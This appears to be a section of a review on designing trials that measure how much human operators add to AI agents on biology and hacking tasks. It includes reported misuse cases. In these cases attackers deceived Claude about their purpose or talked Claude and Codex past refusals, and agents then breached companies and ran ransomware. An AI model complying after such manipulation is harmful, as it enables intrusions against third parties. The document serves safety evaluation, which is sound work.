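*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to measuring everything at once. It collected H, A and T on several sets of questions relevant to biological weapons. Novices worked either with web search alone or with web search and a choice of mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

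The models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is somewhat larger than the ratio of the two accuracies. On a test of knowledge about human pathogens, novices scored 0.104 without the models and 0.413 with them. Experts without AI scored 0.310, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models often scored higher still without the novices:

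| Question set | Models alone (A) | Novices with models (T) | T − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.411 (average) | 0.413 | +0.002 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.492 (best) | 0.253 | −0.239 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.605 (best) | 0.422 | −0.183 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.211 (best) | 0.278 | +0.067 |

Comparing teams with the best model is a demanding test, because a user does not know beforehand which model will do best. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the team advantage was 0.067 over the best model but would be 0.171 over the average model, which scored 0.107.

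In other respects the comparison favours the teams. The models working alone got a single prompt for each question, while the novices had hours, the web, several models to compare and a research tool that writes detailed reports. Because the teams had these advantages, their losses are more convincing than their one win, on Humanity's Last Exam. That gain may come more from web access than from human judgement. Some participants found the exam's questions posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add more when a task is open-ended, but they list this exam as multiple choice with one right answer.

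Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written questions, so the results also depend heavily on how those ten used the models. The researchers found that people who deferred more to the models did better. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but a novice checking an expert-level answer can easily replace it with a worse one.

A chatbot cannot use a pipette, so it scores zero alone on a physical laboratory task. The difference T − A is then just T, and the ratio T/A is undefined. In laboratory trials, the useful comparison is between people with and without AI.

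The largest such trial found little difference in final results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory run by the research organisation Active Site to attempt five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose 77 novices to use leading models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

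There were too few successes to tell whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a post hoc model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

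Partial progress gave clearer signs of a benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it, and those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Like RAND's novices, they seem to have gained more from help with starting than with finishing. They may also have used the models badly, since four in ten never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

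People with AI also did better in a smaller pilot, but the pilot shows how easily such a trial can go wrong. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With four successes among ten people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about a quarter of the time.

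Experts also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, so neither score measures people working on their own. The paper reports four successes with AI and three without after two attempts, but the total without AI should be two, since the paper describes one success on each attempt. It recommends that such studies concentrate on how AI helps instead of looking for statistical significance, but a risk assessment would then still lack an estimate of the size of the effect.

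### Faster research at an AI company

Some developers' safety rules treat AI research as a dangerous capability in its own right, because systems that speed up their own development could advance faster than the safeguards. The evidence here comes from whole teams at work rather than test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

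*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the main estimate, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

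This compares a company with its own past. The earlier pace is not H, because the staff already had AI tools then, and there is no A, because nobody measured what the AI would have achieved without staff.

A doubling of overall progress could mean a much larger gain for each researcher. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment. Model capabilities grow through better algorithms, at rate *a*, and through more computing power for training, at rate *c*, so total progress is *a* + *c*. If total progress doubles while *c* stays the same, the algorithms' rate must rise to 2*a* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*a* times the old rate. Cotra puts this multiple at roughly 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

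Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times as much labour, as if each researcher did ten days' work in one.

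Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to confirm this. But METR's own work gives reasons to be cautious about such reports. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

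That older trial also provides some evidence about A. METR gave an agent a small set of the same software tasks with no developer involved. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. A tester who relied on the automated tests would have concluded that a person could add little, even though a person could have added a great deal by making the code good enough to use. Current agents write far better code, but their solo scores still depend on how their work is graded.

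Even a tenfold gain in labour would count as uplift, not as a tenfold team advantage over agents working alone. The team advantage would be zero if agents did nearly all the work and their supervisors contributed nothing.

### The case that people no longer add anything

These results could be used to make a strong case that human operators have become unnecessary. RAND's agent needed no hacking knowledge from anyone and finished in under an hour what people with chatbots had failed to do in eight. The biology novices scored well below the best models available to them, despite having far more time. When a person did help Claude Code, they did a chore that software could take over. A whole set of challenges cost less than $20, so an attacker might gain more by starting another run than by watching the first one.

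Older research supports the same view. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered experiments that measured people, AI systems and the two together. It found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Those experiments predate today's agents, but models have improved since then, leaving fewer tasks on which the person is better.

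Teams should also have a smaller advantage when agents already score high. If an agent alone solves 95% of a set of tasks, an operator can add at most 5 percentage points.

This last point reflects the tasks more than the people, however. Harder tasks would leave more room for people to improve on the agent's results, and an assessor concerned about catastrophic attacks is interested in the tasks that agents still fail. The meta-analysis also gives a reason to expect some gain on those tasks. An operator only has to recognize where the agent is weak and step in there, as the operators in the campus contest did, and doesn't have to be better than the agent at everything. Most of the people in these studies were also novices, so their results are poor evidence about a skilled attacker who directs agents every day.

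The table shows which scores each study provides.

| Study | H | A | T | AI involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | 2025 chatbots |
| Sperisen and colleagues | No | Nearly | No | 2026 agent |
| Hack The Box, NeuroGrid | Yes, self-selected | No | Yes, self-selected | Late-2025 agents |
| Hack The Box, Project Nightfall | No | No | Unclear | 2026 agents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly 2025 chatbots |
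| Hong and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | 2025 chatbots |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Yes, with expert help | No | Yes, with expert help | ChatGPT o1 |
| METR's developer trial | Yes | On a few tasks | Yes | Early-2025 coding tools |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | No | No | Change over time only | Internal 2026 models |
| Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systems from before 2025 |

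None of these studies gives both A and T for a 2026 hacking agent on the same tasks, so an assessor has no reliable multiplier to apply to a new model's solo score. NeuroGrid's 3.2 compares T with H, so using it to scale up A would be a mistake. The campus contest's 1.17 compares T with A, but it comes from expert help on five challenges that a 2025 agent had failed.

The results support some narrower expectations. Novices who question a strong model on short problems with definite answers will often score lower than the model does alone. Experts who step in after an agent has failed can raise the score, though nobody knows by how much with current agents. In physical laboratory work, a person is still needed if the AI is only a chatbot. If an agent already solves every task in a set, the assessor should find harder tasks before recruiting operators.

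## Choosing the human operator the test should represent

A team score describes a model used by a particular kind of person. The same agent could produce very different values of T with security professionals than with first-year students, so the assessor has to decide whose help to measure before choosing tasks or recruiting participants.

The safety rule behind a test may partly determine which operator the test should represent. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who misused Claude, the company's biology classifier (a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests) exists to keep known biological weapons out of novices' reach. Testing whether novices could obtain such weapons without the classifier would require a trial with novices rather than professional virologists, though the results would not show how much the same model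 could help a state laboratory.

### Four kinds of operator

| Operator | Reasons to choose this operator | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Largest pool of possible attackers; easy to recruit and to divide into similar groups | May waste much of the model's ability |
| Technically able person without domain training | Can install tools, read error messages and repair an agent's environment | The label covers a wide range of people, so recruits need an entry test |
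| Domain expert | Can recognise a bad plan and supply missing facts | Scarce, expensive and very different from one another |
| Organised group | Can divide the work, run many agents and keep going for months | Hard to reproduce in a trial |

People in any of these rows may have a lot of skill with AI or very little. In the campus contest, people who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI often scored well. In Anthropic's crop exercise, the two kinds of skill came from different people, with biologists teamed with experts in language models.

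Real attackers are uneven in the same way. In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* described prompt logs its researchers had recovered from attackers' machines, and rated several operators' skill at the criminal task separately from their programming skill. One operator knew the bulk-email business well but was a beginner-to-intermediate programmer, and often told the AI only what result was needed. But when a report showed that all 2,050 emails sent had arrived, the operator saw that this was implausible and made the AI look for its mistake. A would-be bug hunter in the same collection kept urging the AI to be creative but had no idea where it should look.

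Cisco Talos concludes that an operator's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. The evidence is partly circular because the researchers judged skill from the same logs that show the results, so an operator who achieved a lot would have looked skilled. The email case is stronger than the general conclusion because it shows what the operator knew and how it helped.

### How attackers have divided the work

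In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. The human operators chose the targets, built the framework that ran the agents and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. According to Anthropic's full report, the operators also approved the move from reconnaissance to active attack and the use of stolen credentials. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

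Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It is a share of effort, and does not mean that the agent alone would have achieved 80–90% of the result. Without the human operators, the agent would have had no target or framework. The tester normally provides both in a solo test, so a solo score already includes some of what these operators contributed.

A case from June 2026 involved a much less capable person. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports on an investigation by the research group OALABS, which analysed more than 1,000 agent sessions. The attacker gave vague orders such as "recon this", and Claude worked out what to do, did it and wrote a report on each successful break-in. The attacker mainly said what he wanted and talked his way past refusals. Claude objected only nine times and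 Codex once, mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. The logs contain no evidence that he made any money.

Accounts disagree about whether a person took part in an attack that the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026. Sysdig considers it the first ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, bases that judgement on the agent's behaviour. The agent ran more than 600 distinct pieces of code, which contained explanations of its own reasoning, and went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* lists human involvement in the execution as "none".

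But Clark also said that a person had set up the operation, supplied its servers and chosen the victim, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. This is compatible with the earlier account if "execution" means only what happened after the setup. The agent had an administrator's login for the victim's database from the start. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained the login earlier, while Clark's own report describes its origin as unknown. Clark could not see the agent's instructions, so it is unclear how much of the plan came from the operator.

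The operator doesn't seem to have been an expert. The agent encrypted the victim's data with a key that it never saved, so paying the ransom would not have brought the data back. The payment address matched a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, and Clark could not tell whether the model had made it up or the operator controlled it. Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, reports that an analyst at the security company Expel thought a person still directed the model and looked distinctly unskilled. The attack would count as a success in a test that scored damage, but probably not in one that scored a working extortion scheme. The operator's skill may matter little for causing damage but a great deal for making extortion work.

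By November 2026, criminals had access to ready-made software for working this way. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) draws on attackers' own control screens to describe how they used ARTEX, an AI platform for security testing. They set an objective and left the agents to pursue it, often with very little further involvement. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, although some may belong to legitimate testers. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in one campaign, the attacker sent no instructions after the setup, and the agents produced more than 400,000 messages about 292 targets, or nearly 1,400 per target. Message counts don't measure success, and Mousicos notes that the agents still make mistakes. Even so, attackers gained privileged access within three hours in some intrusions, according to an FBI warning described in *Criminals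 are using ARTEX AI agents to speed up cyberattacks, FBI warns* (Arntz, 2026).

Leaving everything to the AI can also make an attack less effective. Coker (2026), in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, reports a November talk by Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, who says that "AI is only as good as its operator". One criminal group used to write convincing emails in the name of US government bodies. Since the group adopted AI, the text of its emails has often not matched the subject line or the attachment, and some emails have had no text. If AI is the cause, T fell below H in this case.

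These findings fit with Check Point's, since Larson accepts that AI has made attacks faster and easier to scale. An operator who never checks the output can reach many more targets, but with worse attacks. Anyone who had read the group's emails before sending them would have noticed a blank page. The description of the operator should therefore include how closely they check the agent's work, along with their skill.

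The cases Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 covered the whole range of human-agent arrangements. Some attackers used Claude as an engineering assistant, some chose each target and had Claude carry out the attack, and some left groups of agents running for days. People generally chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned them into money themselves. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

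One of the organised groups, which included at least two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations, and some of its agents kept working while the members were away. The group aimed its automated work at organisations around the world but did its hands-on work only against victims in China. A trial that gives each operator one agent and one target would not measure how people choose where to spend their own attention, and that choice may be among the most useful things an organised group does.

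Most dangerous-capability tests start after somebody has chosen a target and stop before anybody tries to profit from the result, so they leave out two of the three jobs that attackers most often keep for themselves. An assessor worried about the amount of damage may accept that. If the concern is profitable crime, the operator needs to do both jobs in the trial too, or T will leave out part of what a person contributes.

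### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Many of these cases came to light because the attackers made mistakes. The June attacker ran his agents on someone else's server, and the owner found them and passed the files to researchers. He had also asked Claude to improve a CV that contained his full name. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study exposed their logs by accident. Careful attackers leave fewer logs, so recovered logs probably make attackers look less competent than they are.

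Developers' reports have a different bias. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse, so they probably make attackers look more capable than most are. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. One platform in its report sent other companies' models the biology requests that Claude would refuse, and no developer can see an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Security companies have a commercial reason to publicise dramatic attacks.

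The cases also rarely show how often attackers fail. One exception is a lone hacktivist in Anthropic's report who tried to breach 42 organisations and got into at least 14, but Anthropic included that case because it was remarkable. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all the misuse in the report involved models less capable than Anthropic's Fable and Mythos classes, and attackers with stronger models may leave more decisions to them.

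Evidence about who would misuse these models is most limited in biology, where the possible harm is greatest. Anthropic's five biology cases involve working scientists, and the company does not assert that any of them intended harm. The cases are evidence that experts want to use these models for research that could be misused, but not of who would attempt an attack.

Assessors can use known cases to confirm that a kind of operator exists and to see what such a person does, but not to estimate how common that kind of operator is. The absence of a known case is weak evidence that a profile is unrealistic.

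### Should experts or novices come first?

The main argument for testing experts first is that they should benefit from a better model before novices do, because they know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. By the time novices succeed in a trial, a developer may have released several models that had already made experts more dangerous.

Past cases give some support for choosing an operator with relevant expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. More recently, the people in Anthropic's weapons-development cases already had hardware expertise and used Claude to write and improve the software. Someone who lacks only one piece of the necessary knowledge may gain more from a model than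 someone who lacks all of it.

One argument for testing with novices is that they vastly outnumber experts. The expected number of extra successful attacks that a model causes within a group is N × w × Δp, where N is the number of people in the group, w is the share willing to attack, and Δp is the increase in a willing person's chance of success. If one person in a million is willing, the expected number of willing people is about 300 among roughly 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the perhaps 200,000 people with biology doctorates.

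If a model raises an expert's chance of success by 20 percentage points, it adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 attacks among the experts. An increase of about 1 in 7,500 would add as many among the 300 novices. A trial with 150 novices would almost certainly miss an increase that small, so a null result would not show that novices are the smaller danger. A trial with experts has a much better chance of detecting a 20-point increase. Even an assessor who thinks that most of the risk comes from novices may therefore learn more from testing experts.

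The calculation assumes that novices and experts are equally willing to attack and would do equal harm if they succeeded, but either assumption could be wrong. Experts may have access to laboratories and materials, and their successful attacks could be much worse. For the most difficult tasks, a model might not raise a novice's chance of success at all, in which case the number of novices makes no difference.

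Agents weaken the timing argument in hacking. With a chatbot, a person had to understand each answer well enough to act on it. Sperisen and colleagues needed no hacking knowledge to get an agent through a whole set of challenges, and the June attacker needed very little. If an agent can complete the task, a novice can benefit almost as soon as an expert.

This is a reason to recruit skilled operators for a first hacking trial. A novice who gives a vague order and waits is doing roughly what a tester does in a solo run, so the solo score, A, is already a good guide to what such a person could achieve with the agent. A may be too high, because novices can also get in the agent's way, but overestimating the danger is the more cautious error. A is much less useful for estimating what an expert could add. The timing argument remains stronger in laboratory biology, where somebody has to do the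 physical work and notice when it goes wrong.

### Training, motivation and time

Two people with the same qualifications can produce different scores if one has practised with the agent. Hong and colleagues gave their laboratory novices four hours of training in using AI, but many of those with AI still never gave it a photograph. Attackers have much longer to learn. The June attacker worked through more than 1,000 sessions, and a researcher in one of Anthropic's biology cases exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. An assessor could let participants practise on separate tasks until their scores stop improving, instead of fixing the hours of training in advance.

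The trial should also reflect how long the attacker could keep going. RAND's trial and Anthropic's biology exercises allowed at most 16 hours, while the hacktivist's campaign lasted a month. An assessor who can't have participants work for a month can spread their hours over several weeks, which gives them time to think, read and leave the agent running. The result still applies only to an attacker who gives up at the same point.

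Participants who earn an hourly wage get the same amount whether they finish the task or not, so they may not try as hard as someone determined to succeed. A substantial bonus for finishing brings their motivation closer to an attacker's, but it can't reproduce an attacker's fear of arrest or willingness to harm people. Participants who know that researchers are watching may also check the agent's work more carefully than a criminal would.

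### A worked operator profile

The assessor should write the profile down before recruiting. Otherwise they may be tempted to describe whoever took part as the intended operator. The profile below is for a test of whether a person makes a hacking agent more dangerous to a company network. The numbers are illustrative.

| Feature | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker represented | A criminal who works alone, with moderate hacking skill and plenty of practice with agents |
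| Hacking skill | One to three years in system administration or junior security testing; solves most easy CTF challenges without AI, but few medium ones |
| Programming skill | Can follow a short script but could not write a large program |
| Skill with AI | At least 100 hours with a coding agent in the past six months, plus a pass on a short practical test |
| Knowledge of the target | Only what an outsider could find; has never seen the tasks or their solutions |
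| Training | Practice with this agent on separate tasks until scores level off, up to ten hours |
| Time | 40 hours over two weeks, with the agent free to run in between |
| Motivation | An hourly wage, and a bonus worth a week's pay for each completed attack |
| Jobs the operator does | Chooses which systems to pursue, reviews findings, and decides when to step in |
| Jobs the assessor does | Chooses the company and sets up the agent |
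| People not represented | Novices, leading specialists and organised groups |

Cisco Talos found this combination of moderate hacking skill and weaker programming in several of the operators it studied. Working alone is also realistic, as the hacktivist case shows. A test with this operator has a fair chance of revealing a team advantage, because the operator knows enough to notice some of the agent's mistakes and has enough practice to correct them. The entry tests matter more than the job titles because another assessor could use the tests to recruit similar people.

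For a biology test, the operator might be someone with a master's degree and laboratory experience in a neighbouring field who has never worked with viruses. The profile should include that gap in experience, because the trial would measure how well the model fills it. If the participants are more or less skilled than the profile requires, the assessor should report the result as applying to people at their skill level and treat the original profile as untested.

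## Choosing the conditions, tasks and budgets

After choosing the operator, an assessor decides what to compare that person's results with. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least the three conditions that give H, A and T, all on the same tasks. The people without AI keep their ordinary tools, because taking these away would make the AI look more useful than it is.

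Dividing T by H gives the uplift ratio, and dividing T by the higher of H and A gives a synergy ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues include the AI-alone condition partly to catch cases where a person merely passes on the model's output. If T is close to A, that may be what happened, but the operators may also have improved the results on some tasks and worsened them on others. The assessor therefore needs results for each task as well as the averages.

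### More attempts for the agent alone

An attacker can easily buy another run, but these conditions leave that out. A team costs more than a solo run because it uses a person's time and often more of the model's time. An assessor should therefore add a fourth condition, in which the agent works alone but gets extra attempts worth the team's added time and cost. The agent's score in this condition is the matched solo score (A⁺).

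Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of attempts, at $20 each. With an operator whose time costs $80, it solves the task 70% of the time. The team advantage over a single run is 40 percentage points, but the team costs $100, which would pay for five solo attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so the money would be better spent on more runs. Without the fourth condition, the assessor would credit the operator with a gain that a script could exceed by rerunning the agent.

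Extra attempts do not help, however, when an agent fails in the same way every time, and this is when operators are most valuable. In the campus contest, for example, the agent's machine lacked a display, and more attempts would not have provided one.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| T with H | How much does the agent help this kind of person? |
| T with A | How much does this person add to one run of the agent? |
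| A⁺ with A | How much do extra attempts add? |
| T with A⁺ | Does the person add more than the same money spent on extra attempts? |

The price of an operator's hour is debatable, since a criminal working alone does not pay a wage. The assessor can avoid fixing one price by recording the agent's solo score after one attempt, two attempts and so on, which lets readers choose the comparison they find realistic. Someone or something must also recognise the successful attempt. In a capture-the-flag task, the flag does this automatically. If the output is a written plan, the agent has to choose one of its plans, and the assessor should score that one.

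### How much help to allow

"Working with an operator" can mean anything from restarting a crashed program to taking over the keyboard, and existing studies often mix these kinds of help. The four levels below are a proposed way to separate them, not an established method. Each level addresses a weakness in an earlier study.

| Permitted help | What the operator may do | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
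| None | Nothing after the first instruction | Some near-solo results, such as RAND's retest, included small repairs |
| Repair only | Restart a hung process, install a tool or supply a blocked file, without commenting on the target or method | In the campus contest, repairs and expert advice came together |
| Hints | Send the agent messages, but run no commands | The hints in the ARTEMIS trial came from people who knew the answers |
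| Full direction | Anything, including stopping the agent, changing its target or doing a step by hand | The operators in the campus contest saw only the challenges the agent had failed |

If repairs alone raise the score greatly, the assessor should fix the test and measure A again. Any further rise with hints comes from the operator's knowledge, and any rise from hints to full direction comes from the operator's control over the run. A hint also interrupts the agent, so a careful trial would include some runs with an uninformative message of the same length, as Shao and colleagues did.

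The boundaries between levels need written rules. For example, telling the agent to "look at the backup server" is a hint, but pasting in a working command is doing the step for it. The software can enforce some of these rules by giving operators at the hint level a message box but no command line. At every level, operators should be present from the start of every task, including tasks the agent would have solved alone, so that they can hurt its performance as well as help it.

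Running all four levels is expensive, so a small trial should keep only the lowest and highest and sort the interventions by type afterwards, although this cannot show how the agent would have done with hints alone.

### Safe tasks that stand in for harmful ones

An assessor who uses proxy tasks needs some evidence that results on them predict results on the harmful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to get it. The assessor describes every task by a list of features. Their example list has 18, including complexity, the biology and programming knowledge required, and how easily others could detect the work. A formula turns two tasks' lists into a similarity score. The assessor then checks whether performance on the proxy predicts performance on other safe tasks that are about as similar to it as the harmful task is.

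The paper suggests an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as a standard. R² is the share of the variation in results that a prediction accounts for, and "out-of-sample" means that the prediction is tested on tasks that weren't used to fit it. This is a low bar, since at 0.25 three quarters of the variation is unexplained. The paper's appendix sets an even lower bar, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06. An assessor should use the R² standard because it is stricter.

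As an example, the appendix also compares designing a protocol for a harmless protein with planning how to acquire biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The similarity is 0.78, and the formula gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the formula's parameters for illustration, so the method still needs real data. With these parameters, the formula would give a 68% chance even if the two tasks had a similarity of zero.

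It also doesn't extend to the dangerous task itself, which nobody can run to check the prediction. A proxy that predicts uplift may also fail to predict the team advantage. For example, a written biology exam might reliably predict which models help novices but not whether a virologist improves an agent's plan. The check should therefore use the quantity the trial will report, which here is T − A.

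Hacking tests have less of this problem because a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack exercises, can run the same software as a real company. But a range usually lacks the size, ordinary users and defenders of a real company's network.

### Zero Energy and tasks that are too easy

A hard task can quickly become so easy that it no longer shows a team advantage. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that illustrates this.

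AISI's Zero Energy range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The agents started on a machine with network access but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy without human help the first time AISI tested them.

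| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the report's many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and disabled a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and, unusually for today, had no cloud services. A router error let the agents pass off their connections as internal, so they could skip the intended first step of breaking into the outer machines. The computers ran automated protection, but there was no human or AI security team to respond.

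AISI adds that a person steering the agent could improve the results, but it did not test this. On this range, a person could not have improved either Astra model's success rate, only the time or cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solve took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, each roughly a third of the median. An operator who recognised the quicker route might bring more runs down to that level. But paying a person $80 an hour to watch a median run would cost $1,232, enough to pay for seven more runs.

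With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same range could show a team advantage, because any score above zero would be an improvement. But the range might also be too hard for a team using that model, and then T would be zero too and the trial would be uninformative. Partial credit, such as points for each machine the agent controls, can show an operator's contribution even when nobody finishes the range.

The budget affects the room for improvement as much as the task does. More than half of GPT-6 Astra's solves would have counted as failures under a 40-hour limit. If an assessor had given the solo agent 40 hours and the team longer, the extra time alone would have made the team look better. Solo and team attempts should have the same limits on model fees and running time, and the limits should be high enough that few runs reach them.

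Benchmark results can help assessors find tasks on which scores can still rise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports average success rates of 100% on simulated network attacks, 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% on evasion (avoiding detection). The evasion score hardly changed from the 51% of the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although the model solved AISI's hardened range. "Hardened" clearly covers different levels of difficulty, so an assessor has to measure A on the actual tasks instead of relying on labels.

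The usual way to do this is to run the agent alone on a large pool of candidate tasks and keep those it does not reliably solve. However, the scores from these screening runs understate how well the agent does alone on the tasks that are kept. Suppose the agent has an even chance of solving each task, and the assessor runs each one once and keeps the failures. The recorded solo score on the remaining tasks is zero, but a second solo run would solve half of them. If an operator joins for that second run and contributes nothing, the team advantage will appear to be 50 percentage points. The assessor must therefore discard the screening runs and measure A again on the chosen tasks.

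### What active defenders would add

In a general statement about its ranges, AISI said they lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has some defensive tools, but an agent there can still set off alerts without penalty.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders hardened the machines, watched for intrusions and responded to them. The attacker captured between 41% and 100% of the available flags or machines without defenders, and between 0% and 55% with them.

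Those two ranges of figures cover different sets of networks, so the paired results are better evidence. On one network with 6 machines and another with 30, the most effective defence cut the number of flags the attacker captured from all of them to none. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker went from controlling all 16 machines to none. In a company scenario, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to about a third of its speed.

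The choice of defender matters a great deal. In the company scenario, a smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times as fast as a larger one did, but the smaller model failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker then took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defence.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will stay difficult because better models improve both sides. This is true only if the assessor upgrades the defender along with the attacker, and then a change in the score no longer shows how much the attacker has improved. For comparisons between models, or between A and T, the defender should stay the same.

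None of these experiments included a human operator. Defenders would probably give a skilled operator more to do, such as deciding when to pause to avoid detection, which alarms matter and whether a suspiciously easy server is a trap. But a slow operator could hold the team back. On one set of networks, the AI defenders finished their first round of strengthening in 3 to 15 minutes, so an attacker that waits for a person's approval may find the way in already closed. Adding defenders could therefore increase or reduce the team's advantage, so a trial with them would be much more informative than another run on an undefended network.

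A⁺ also overstates the agent's ability when the network has defenders and each extra attempt starts on a fresh copy. The defenders then have no memory of earlier attempts, whereas a real security team would remember them and might have blocked the attacker. To measure the overstatement, the assessor can run some sets of attempts one after another on a single copy.

### Assigning people and runs

Comparing T with H requires random assignment, which Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest lacked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Nobody has tested whether following them produces better AI studies, but most of the advice is long-standing practice in those fields.

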